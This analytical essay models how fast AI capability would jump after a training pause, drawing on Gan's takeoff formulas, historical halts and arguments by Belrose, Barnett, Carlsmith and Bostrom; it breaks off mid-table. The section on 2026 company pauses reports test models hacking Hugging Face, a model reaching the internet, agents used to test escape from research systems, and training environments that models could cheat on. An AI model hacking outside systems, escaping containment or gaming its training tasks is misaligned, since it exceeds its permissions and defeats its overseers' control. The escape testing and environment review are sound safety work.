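The number 1.828, which equals 2^1.5 − 1, measures the total research that the takeoff period requires. The factor 2^(−d/12) reduces this total because the laboratory restarts with more capacity.

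Gan uses the formula to find how quickly a secret programme could run through the takeoff period in a game about cheating on an agreement. A lawful restart follows the same equation. Gan's figures are about 11.2 months after a 12-month pause and 6.5 after 24 months. The figure for 36 months is arithmetic from the same formula:

1. Three years are three doublings, so 2^(−36/12) = 1/8 = 0.125.
2. 1.828 × 0.125 = 0.2286.
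3. log₂(1.2286) = 0.297.
4. 12 × 0.297 = 3.6 months.

This agrees with another result in the paper, in which a leading country that restarts after a 36-month pause finishes in month 39.6. The table adds two more quantities calculated from the equation.

| Length of pause | Pace on restarting, compared with no pause | Takeoff period | Time spent in the upper half of the index | End of takeoff period, counted from the start of the pause |
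|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 months | 2.9 months | Month 18 |
| 12 months | 2 times | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | Month 23.2 |
| 24 months | 4 times | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | Month 30.5 |
| 36 months | 8 times | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | Month 39.6 |

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months, because the laboratory makes up 56% of the delay. It makes up 48% of a 24-month pause and 40% of a 36-month one. In AI Impacts' terms, these results fall roughly halfway between resuming and catching up.

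The shorter takeoff periods in the table assume that the laboratory puts half its compute into capability research, as it would have without the pause. It doesn't have to go this fast. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a laboratory starting a year late could repeat the original path at its original speed by putting an eighth of its compute into this research, and one starting two years late would need only about 3%.

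### What the figures depend on

These are single-author working papers from October and November 2026, and Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18-month figure comes from AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Gan also cites forecasts from the group's model, with medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. For a two-year pause, the formula gives a takeoff of 2.7 months if it would have lasted 9 months without the pause, and 17.5 months if it would have lasted 36.

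The power of one half is also an assumption. If the takeoff period would again last 18 months without a pause, a two-year pause shortens it to about 10 months with a power of one quarter, instead of 6.5 with a power of one half. With a power of one, which means that doubling research compute doubles the pace, it shortens to about 3 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, whatever the agreement does to investment, and lists this as a limitation of the work. Growth would probably be slower during most pauses. The formula can also use the earlier hardware estimates for a two-year pause. If compute grows by a factor of M during the pause and resumes doubling every six months afterward, the takeoff period lasts 12 × log₂(1 + 1.828/√M) months.

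| Purchases during a two-year pause | Growth in compute | Takeoff period afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 months |
| Same computing capacity every month | 2.8 times | 12.8 months |
| Same spending every month on improving chips | 3.8 times | 11.5 months |
| Growing 2.5 times a year | 6.3 times | 9.5 months |
| Enough to double the stock every six months | 16 times | 6.5 months |

At the earlier middle estimate of three- to fourfold growth, the formula therefore gives a takeoff period of about a year, two thirds of its original length. Gan gets a much shorter period of 6.5 months.

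The formula assumes that the pause begins at the start of the takeoff period. If it begins later, laboratories have less progress left to make after the pause, and they make it faster. Gan's more general version in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* implies that a laboratory that stops for a year at month 12 of the takeoff period, with six months left, would finish about 3.3 months after restarting. An agreement signed soon would probably take effect before AI fully automates coding. Laboratories would then reach that milestone after the pause and begin the takeoff period with more compute than if they had never paused.

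The equation has no separate term for accumulated improvements in training methods. Gan assumes that countries complying with a pause stop all capability research, so only chips accumulate. If the agreement allows research on methods, the equation understates the speed of the restart. Replacing M with the full 144-fold growth in effective compute from the earlier example gives about two and a half months. That is a very rough lower limit, because more efficient training doesn't reduce the compute needed for every experiment by the same factor.

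### What slows a restart

Gan's equation leaves out an important constraint, which is that developers build AI in generations that each take months. In the equation, capability rises continuously, as if a laboratory's AI became slightly better every day. After a three-year pause, this gives 3.6 months for the entire takeoff period, barely longer than a single 100-day training run.

Developers also can't gain much by training for longer, because a laboratory that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that is still training. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. In a separate analysis of hardware and software trends, Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

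More chips can shorten a run of a given size. Take a laboratory whose fleet grew 16-fold and whose largest run before the pause took 100 days. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, it could repeat the old run in about six days, finish one four times as large in 25 days, and then finish one 16 times as large in 100 days. The three runs would take about 131 days in total, so the laboratory could go through the intermediate sizes without losing much time. The work doesn't divide perfectly, though, because each training step needs the result of the one before, and beyond some point extra chips stop helping.

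The final training run is also only the last stage of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before it: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing which ideas work, and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI, relying on media reports, found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final runs or serving users. Laboratories could do some of this preparation during a pause, but not the experiments that exceed its limits. When the pause ended, they would have a backlog of these experiments, which they could run partly in parallel.

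Scaling up many times over can also go wrong. Settings that work in a small run can make a large one unstable, and more chips mean more hardware failures to recover from. A laboratory with two years' worth of untested methods will want to use many of them together. If the result disappoints, its engineers have to find out which method caused the problem, and a failed 100-day run sets the laboratory back more than three months. Most laboratories would probably do an intermediate run first, particularly if they expected their rivals to have the same trouble.

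Cluster networking seems a weaker obstacle, because laboratories don't have to wait for one large site to be built. Epoch AI notes that developers trained several of the largest models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its chips "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides between its own work and its customers. Anthropic adds that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so moving chips to research would mean turning customers away.

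A shortage of data or experienced staff could also hold a laboratory back. Developers usually increase model size and data in proportion, so a run with 16 times the compute needs roughly four times the data. A laboratory that spent the pause collecting data may have enough. Keeping experienced staff is harder, since people who know how to manage a run on a hundred thousand chips may leave if they go two years without one. AI Impacts also argues that progress helps laboratories keep their researchers.

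Finally, developers test a new AI model before they release it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. This delays when the public first sees the jump, but doesn't necessarily slow the next generation, because the developer can use the new model in its own research immediately. Testing would slow the takeoff period only if developers had to finish it before using the model internally.

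### Delays before the restart and delays throughout

A delay before the first new run and a delay in every generation have different effects. Suppose laboratories need six months after a two-year pause to rewire clusters and rebuild teams, with no progress in that time. In Gan's formula, this is the same as a 30-month pause. The takeoff period then ends 10.8 months after the pause instead of 6.5, but it lasts only 4.8 months because compute kept growing while the laboratories prepared. Governments would get more warning, but capability would then rise even faster.

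A delay that applies throughout the takeoff period lengthens it. If customers kept enough chips to leave research with a quarter of the compute instead of half, the takeoff period after a two-year pause would last 8.6 months instead of 6.5. Making every generation wait for a training run and a round of tests has a larger effect. A laboratory that needs six months per generation and can't safely increase its runs more than fivefold each time would need two generations, or a year, to use a 16-fold build-up. At the pre-pause growth rate of five times a year, the same increase would have taken about 21 months, so progress would still be faster than before the pause, but less than twice as fast.

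A planner should therefore distinguish practical obstacles that delay laboratories once from those that recur in every generation. Rewiring a cluster or hiring a team mostly causes a single delay, and laboratories that know when the pause will end can do much of this work beforehand. Every generation also needs time for training runs and for finding out what went wrong when a run fails. So even in a laboratory that prepared well, the first new generation after a two-year pause seems more likely to take around half a year than a few weeks.

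### From a jump in compute to a jump in capability

METR's time horizons for software tasks give one way to convert growth in compute into growth in capability. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year over the same period, as in the earlier example, then each 12-fold increase let models complete tasks about 3.3 times as long, and a 144-fold increase would let them complete tasks about 11 times as long.

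The conversion is rough. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved 3.5-fold, effective compute would grow 17.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and the same 144-fold build-up would lengthen tasks only about eightfold. An AI that could handle programming tasks of two working days before the pause could handle tasks of three to four and a half weeks afterwards. That would be a large change for anyone employing programmers, though it is about what two ordinary years of progress would have brought.

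The jump would also depend on how laboratories used the new chips. They could train a larger model, which would take more compute to run, leaving them with fewer copies. They could train a smaller model for longer, which would be less capable but let them run many more copies. Or they could put most of the chips into reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring, such as programming, and make large gains on those tasks but few elsewhere. A forecast based on total FLOP would be the same in all three cases, so inspectors would have to watch the first runs after the pause to see which kind of jump was coming.

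The jump could be larger or smaller than forecast. Smooth averages can hide abrupt changes in particular abilities, and an AI that completes nearly every step of a task may become useful only when it can complete the last one. A moderate rise on a general index could therefore bring a sudden change in what people can do with AI. But a laboratory could also use far more compute and gain little if it had run short of good data.

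### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could make the jump larger because it feeds the gains back into research. With human researchers, a laboratory that leaves a pause with 16 times the chips still has about the same number of people to design experiments and interpret results. This is one reason to expect diminishing returns from extra compute. If AI takes over that work, the same chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. A power higher than one half might then be more realistic, and the takeoff period after a two-year pause would shorten from 6.5 months towards the 3 months that a power of one gives.

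Gan represents another part of the feedback with the tenfold rise in research productivity. This rise doesn't affect how much a pause shortens the takeoff period in the formula, because the shortening is the same for any pattern of productivity that gives 18 months without a pause. But self-improvement does reduce the time laboratories spend in the upper half of the index, where systems are most capable, and a pause reduces it further. With the tenfold rise, the upper half takes 2.9 months without a pause and 1.4 months after a two-year pause. If productivity stayed constant and the whole period still took 18 months without a pause, the upper half would take 6.8 months, or 3 months after a two-year pause.

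The same feedback also means that a pause sets the laboratory back further. Without the pause, AI models built in the first year would have helped to build those of the second, and the laboratory can't make up for that lost help just by switching on more chips. It restarts with the models it had when the pause began, perhaps with better tools around them. Until the first new generation of models is ready, automated research can speed up only as much as running more copies of the old ones allows.

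How quickly the feedback sets in depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. If AI can already do most research tasks, laboratories can put many more AI systems to work on research as soon as the pause ends. If it still needs people to choose the experiments and judge the results, people will largely set the pace for the first generation of models after the pause, and the steep rise in capability will come later.

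## Checking the forecast against halts that have ended

The catch-up model and Gan's equation both predict faster progress after a pause than before it. History offers a rough check, because wars, laws and treaties have stopped other activities that later resumed. AI Impacts looked for cases where progress was faster after a halt than before it and found none.

### A search for overhangs in other technologies

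In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) considers technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips and fast cars depend on engines. He counts a case as an overhang if an outside event stops progress in the technology while the input keeps improving, and progress afterwards is much faster than before until the technology returns to its old trend. He excludes stops with technical causes because policymakers can learn little from them about the effects of a ban.

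He went through the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of sudden progress. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He first looked for graphs with a clear trend, a stop and then a rapid return to the trend, and only then asked what had caused the pattern. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

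The land speed record came closest to showing the forecast jump. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Heninger notes that record cars attract little money. If they had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

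The graph of optical cable capacity came closest to the forecast shape, but the cause was technical. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Heninger found no usable data on its production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it.

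He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed a year later, they did so under strict guidelines.
- A ban drives away investors and skilled people, and the people take longer to come back.
- If the banned technology was a major customer for the input, the input improves more slowly too. Record cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses.

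He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if a ban ended at all.

Most of the several hundred graphs contain no stop imposed from outside, so they can't show what happens after one. Of the cases that roughly fit Heninger's conditions, Prohibition lacks the necessary data and the land speed record shows a partial catch-up. The search therefore gives good reason to think that complete halts followed by complete reopenings are rare, but little evidence of what happens when one occurs. Heninger's first reason also doesn't apply to planning a simultaneous end, since the plan assumes that the ban does end.

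Readers raised similar objections. A commenter on AI Impacts' site argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A LessWrong commenter asked why the answer was "No" when the land speed record seemed to fit.

The longest dispute was about warships. A commenter proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example of a halt followed by a surge. The commenter counted American aircraft carriers, giving small escort carriers less weight, and found that the fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many navies and found what seemed to be an overhang for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. He then decided that the data were too poor to use, partly because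 they mixed warships with support vessels. Bean, who writes the blog Naval Gazing, objected that America built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have built that many in peacetime, with or without treaties.

### Battleships after the naval treaties

The number of battleships that navies started between the end of the treaties and the outbreak of war is a better test than the wartime fleet. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and any of the five could end it for all of them by giving notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired on 31 December 1936, along with most of the limits in the London treaty of 1930. By then the United States, Britain and Japan had gone at least 14 years without starting a battleship.

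Britain ordered two battleships in July 1936 and laid both down on 1 January 1937, the first day the naval treaties allowed it. The British, American and Japanese navies started seven battleships that year and had started a total of fourteen by the end of 1939. Japan's *Yamato*, which its designers had been working on since 1934, displaced more than 60,000 tons, compared with the old treaty limit of 35,000.

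With two years' notice, governments had been able to prepare designs and place orders, but they had no spare shipyards. Much of the industry that made heavy armour and gun mountings had closed for lack of battleship orders, and Britain ended up ordering some of its armour from Czechoslovakia. The first of the new British ships entered service in December 1940, almost four years after work on it began. The three navies also built no faster than they had before the halt, when the United States alone had started at least a dozen battleships and battlecruisers in 1920 and 1921.

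So when the treaties ended, countries rushed to start new ships and moved to a much larger type, but they did not build faster than the old rate. The rush also had other causes, since Germany was rearming, Japan invaded China in 1937, and many of the old battleships were due for replacement. Some limits also survived, because the United States, Britain and France had agreed in 1936 to keep restricting the size of individual ships, though not their number.

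### Nuclear tests after the moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, without a treaty, inspections or an agreed end date. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. None of the three tested for another 20 months. France, which had not joined the halt, began testing in February 1960.

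The Soviet Union ended the moratorium alone. It announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July, less than eight weeks earlier. They could act that quickly because the laboratories and test sites had kept working and new designs were waiting to be tested.

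The table gives the number of tests in each year, from the lists that governments later published.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

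In the 16 months after it resumed nuclear testing, the Soviet Union carried out 138 tests, compared with 83 in all the years before the moratorium. A test in October 1961 had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three times that of any earlier explosion.

The United States was less ready. It began small underground tests in Nevada within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. When President Kennedy announced them in March 1962, he blamed secret Soviet preparations and said the country now knew "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

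This is the strongest surge among the historical cases, with about 50% more tests in 1962 than in 1958. The 1958 figure was already unusually high, because the United States fitted nearly half of that year's tests into the last seven weeks before the halt. Even so, the surge did not make up for the tests that the moratorium had prevented. The four countries carried out 252 tests from 1959 to 1962, compared with the 342 they would have carried out at the average rate of 1957 and 1958. The surge lasted less than two years, because in August 1963 the three original parties signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

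The number of weapons tests measures activity, as the number of training runs after an AI pause would. Neither count directly measures how much stronger the weapons or models become.

### Clothing after the end of textile quotas

For decades rich countries had limited how much clothing and cloth they imported from each developing country. In 1995 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to remove these quotas over ten years. Importing countries had to immediately lift quotas on products that made up 16% of their 1990 imports, then on another 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% on 1 January 2005. They could choose which products to include at each stage, and they left most of the clothing that competed with their own factories until last, so most of the change came on a single day for all exporters in the organisation.

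In the first three months of 2005, American imports of Chinese cotton trousers and knitted cotton shirts were more than ten times as high as a year earlier. Over the whole year, American textile and clothing imports from China rose by about half, to roughly $22 billion. Imports from India rose by about a quarter and those from Bangladesh by about a fifth, while those from South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Mexico fell. Total American textile and clothing imports grew by only about 7%, so most of China's gain came at the expense of other exporters.

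Chinese factories could respond within weeks because they already made clothes for their home market and for countries without quotas. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2009) found that the American import price of Chinese goods fell by 38% in 2005 in the categories where quotas had limited exports, and changed little in the others. The quotas had also kept many capable firms out. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) found that both the rise in volume and the fall in price came mainly from firms entering the trade, rather than from firms that had held export licences.

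China gained most because the quotas had restricted it most. Lifting a common ceiling on AI training could have the same effect. A laboratory that could train at 16 times the ceiling would gain far more than one that could barely reach it, even though the rule changes for both on the same day.

The goods whose imports had surged most faced limits again within a year. The European Union negotiated new limits on Chinese clothing in June 2005, and the United States did so in November. Both had a legal way to respond because China had accepted the possibility of such limits when it joined the World Trade Organization.

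### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have stopped and restarted some of their own training. These pauses involve the right technology, but they were short and partial.

OpenAI's first pause came after its test models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

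The most useful evidence is what happened to OpenAI's chips after 7 August, when the company placed extra restrictions on Astra, its strongest model at the time, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. In August, experiments per researcher also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI had more compute by then. In a partial pause, then, researchers use the free chips for whatever the rules still allow, and some of that work may produce better methods for later.

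OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a model had reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the 11 days, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access when training resumed. Both restarts resemble the return of recombinant DNA research in 1975, because each time the work was allowed again under tighter rules.

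Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for several weeks, but only on its riskier environments. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, while some environments still awaited a manual review or a better monitor. In April the company had also frozen all changes to its environments for about a month. Staff used the time to test and repair them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as tasks that models could cheat on. The freeze is a small example of how training material can improve during a halt, since Anthropic ended it with environments it had checked more carefully.

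The company's third halt, the delay in pretraining its next model, has not ended. It runs from November to January, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by then. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the halt changes. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway.

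None of these pauses lasted long enough for much effective compute to build up. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows by about a third in six weeks and about 8% in 11 days. A gain of a third would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models. OpenAI's posts of August and September do not compare the pace of its research before and after the halt.

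The pauses also did not end together. Each company restarted when it judged its own safeguards good enough, while its rivals carried on. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that has paused alone has lost ground and may hurry to regain it, but it does not face several competitors restarting at the same time.

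### What separates the surges from the quiet restarts

The halts differed most clearly in whether people had kept the means to restart. Chinese clothing factories and Soviet weapons laboratories were already working, and activity jumped within weeks. The United States had let its ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere run down and needed eight months to resume. The armour works and gun factories needed to build battleships no longer existed, and new ships took about four years.

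A surge also requires that people still want what the halt prevented. Retailers wanted cheaper clothes throughout the years of import quotas, and both sides in the Cold War had reasons to test nuclear weapons. By contrast, Americans drank less after Prohibition ended than they had before it began.

Whether a surge develops, and how long it lasts, also depends on the rules that follow a halt. New rules on recombinant DNA replaced the old ones at once, which left no period without rules in which a surge could develop. Surges did begin in nuclear testing and Chinese clothing, but governments cut them short by imposing new limits in 1963 and 2005.

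Activity rose greatly after all three halts, whether or not they ended for everyone at once. Battleship limits and textile quotas ended for all parties together, but the largest surge followed a moratorium that one party broke. In each case, the rise came from those who had prepared for it, with either years of public notice or a few weeks of secret notice.

These cases can't show how often halts end in a surge, because they are well known partly for what happened after the halts ended. They are more useful for judging a particular agreement. A training pause that lets companies keep serving customers would also let them keep their chips, engineers and income, which makes it more like the clothing quotas than the battleship treaties. Large training runs would therefore probably start within days or weeks of the end date, unless the agreement sets new limits before the old ones expire.

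## Weighing the jump against the time the pause gained

A pause can be worth having even if ending it causes a jump in capability. A two-year pause gives safety researchers two more years to work with existing models before stronger ones arrive. But they then have less time with each stronger model, because progress is faster after the pause. Whether the pause is worth it depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models and how the danger of AI development changes with its speed.

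### Belrose's case that a pause weakens safety research

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Alignment research works by trial and error, in which researchers watch how a model behaves, correct it and watch again. She thinks a pause breaks this loop, because researchers can only test their ideas on models they already know how to control. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory and small experiments, which she thinks taught them very little about the models that came later.

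Her other main argument is about the speed of progress after the pause. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use the older, tested model to help check the new one. A sudden jump takes away that help and leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. She expected chips to double in performance per dollar every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause each dollar would buy 16 times the performance. Ending the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it.

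Belrose mostly objected to a pause that left out some countries, because unsafe research could move to them. That objection doesn't apply to a pause that binds everyone, but she opposes a global pause too, because she fears the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Her comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now than when she made it. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, while one starting in 2027 would leave them with far stronger models. Gan reports Amodei's argument that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the main purpose of restraint is to make time for alignment research on actual AI systems. He expects AI to do much of that research,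 since human researchers are few and slow.

An agreement that allowed such research would let researchers keep learning by trial and error on existing models. They still couldn't observe how the next generation will behave, so a narrower form of Belrose's objection remains, that what they learn may not carry over.

### Whether the jump could outweigh the pause itself

The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published later, distinguishes two claims that critics often conflate: that the overhang makes a pause less useful than its length suggests, and that it makes a pause worse than no pause. The second claim is much stronger because it requires a side effect of the pause to outweigh its direct effect, which is delay. The essay accepts that this sometimes happens, but says one should start out doubting it.

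A pause would lose time overall only if laboratories then used up the overhang much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Many people who worry about overhangs already expect the last stage before superintelligence to take only a couple of years. On that view, the overhang does serious harm only if laboratories use it up within months, or perhaps a year. The essay argues that this is unlikely because a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and staff together, and some of the missing work has to be done in sequence.

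This part of the reply is less convincing for a pause that lets companies keep serving customers, since they would probably keep buying chips. Gan's estimates for the takeoff period after a two-year pause, between 6.5 months and about a year, also fall inside the range that the essay concedes would be harmful. As a rough comparison, if the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 6.5, researchers gain 24 months with existing models and lose 11.5 months with stronger ones. That is a net gain if a month with existing models is at least half as useful as a month with the stronger ones. If the takeoff period shrinks only to a year, a month with existing models needs to be only a quarter as useful.

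Months with stronger models aren't equally valuable, though. Someone who thinks basic methods of testing and control apply to models of any strength would count nearly all of the 24 months gained, while someone who thinks researchers can learn useful things only from the most capable models would ignore most of those months and count only the time lost near the end.

### Barnett's fear that nobody would dare to restart

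Matthew Barnett, also writing in 2023, thought an overhang could do harm before any jump took place. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the expected jump, and governments may respond by extending the pause. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end. One of his examples is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, which the government planned for three months but which became part of a programme to close every nuclear plant. He also expected regulators to demand proof that new AI is safe, which developers might be unable to give for decades.

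A fixed end date is a partial answer. Training becomes legal again on that date unless governments agree to extend the pause, whereas an open-ended pause lasts until they agree to end it. Governments could still extend a fixed pause, especially if the forecasts looked alarming as the date approached.

If the pause is likely to become endless, as Barnett fears, then a sudden jump is less likely. Laboratories can't release the overhang all at once if governments keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. The worst case would be a government that extends the pause several times and then gives way under pressure, because the overhang would have grown with every extension.

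Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large group of countries could hold a pause for a few years, perhaps much longer. He is close to Barnett on the standard for ending it, since he thinks a demand for proof of safety ignores the downsides of each further year of waiting.

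### How long a delay is worth its cost

In a 2026 paper, which Carlsmith summarises, Bostrom tries to work out the harm of delay, counting only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, everyone who dies while waiting loses that benefit. Another year of delay is then worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than people's yearly chance of dying from other causes. Bostrom puts that yearly chance of death at 2.5% and finds that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. This holds even if the risk from AI starts at 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

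Carlsmith considers 2.5% too high and uses 0.75%, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. He also gives weight to future generations, for whom delay matters mainly because something other than AI might destroy civilisation first, a chance he puts at about 0.1% a year. A pause would then be worth continuing if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

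The risk added by the jump has to be subtracted from the safety gained during the pause. If safety research during a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points, but a hurried restart raises it by five, the net gain is one point, or half a point per year. That gain justifies the pause if each year of waiting does as much harm as 0.1 points of added risk, but not if it does as much as 1 point.

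Carlsmith lists an overhang among the ways restraint can backfire, since stored-up progress could harm a society that hasn't adapted to it. Bostrom's paper also names a compute overhang. Carlsmith worries more that enforcing a pause might require a single international project or one dominant country, either of which could abuse its power, and that a pause might let authoritarian states catch up. He warns against planning for one pause after which the race resumes as before. He prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with developers allowed to proceed once they meet that level's safety standard.

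### Counting the danger by month and by step

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how a faster restart could lower the risk. It divides the danger into two parts, using a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Gan compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed carries some risk.

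Hazards add up over time. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's scenario, a takeoff period at full speed has a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure taken from an example by AI Futures Project. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, half of which is state hazard and half step hazard.

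Suppose a laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and learns nothing about safety in that time.

1. While it waits, the existing model adds 0.00235 of hazard a month, or 0.028 over the year.
2. When it restarts, it has more compute and moves through each later level of capability faster. Fewer months with dangerous models save 0.201 of state hazard.
3. It still has to make the same advances, so total step hazard does not change.

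The pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.173, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 70.3%. In this accounting, the pause helps only because of the overhang. If compute did not grow during the pause, the laboratory would restart at its old pace, save nothing, and face a 75.7% probability of catastrophe.

A pause that starts later in the takeoff period keeps a more dangerous model in use. By month 12.8, counting from the point at which AI fully automates coding, state hazard is more than nine times as high as at the start. A year-long pause starting then adds as much hazard as the faster restart saves, about 0.27, and one that starts later raises the overall risk. A pause agreed before AI fully automates coding would come before this break-even point, when pausing still lowers the risk. If the takeoff period would have lasted 36 months without a pause, Gan finds that the break-even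 point moves to month 30.

The result depends on several other assumptions:

- Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Slower growth means a smaller saving.
- State hazard rises steeply with capability. If it were the same at every level, the pause would raise the risk, because the takeoff period would end about five months later and all of those months would add hazard.
- The danger ends with the takeoff period. If the most capable models stay dangerous afterwards, hurrying towards them is less attractive.

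The break-even month does not depend on the 75% starting probability, because a lower one shrinks the loss from waiting and the gain from the pause in the same proportion. In surveys of AI researchers, for instance, the median probabilities are 5% to 10%. If the probability started at 10%, the same pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower it to 8.8%.

### If danger rises faster than speed

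The most important assumption is that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed. Under this assumption, a laboratory that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total stays the same.

Economists have studied the same question for technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress often lowers total risk, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. A December 2025 version finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero. It also makes an important exception, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), for cases where danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In those cases, faster growth makes the transition itself more dangerous.

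For example, without a pause, a laboratory might take 12 months to develop its next generation of models, with 0.01 of state hazard and 0.01 of step hazard each month. With a one-year pause, it would first spend the year with an existing model, which adds 0.002 of hazard a month, and then develop the next generation in six months.

| | No pause | Pause, step hazard proportional to speed | Pause, step hazard rises with the square of speed |
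|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 | 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 |
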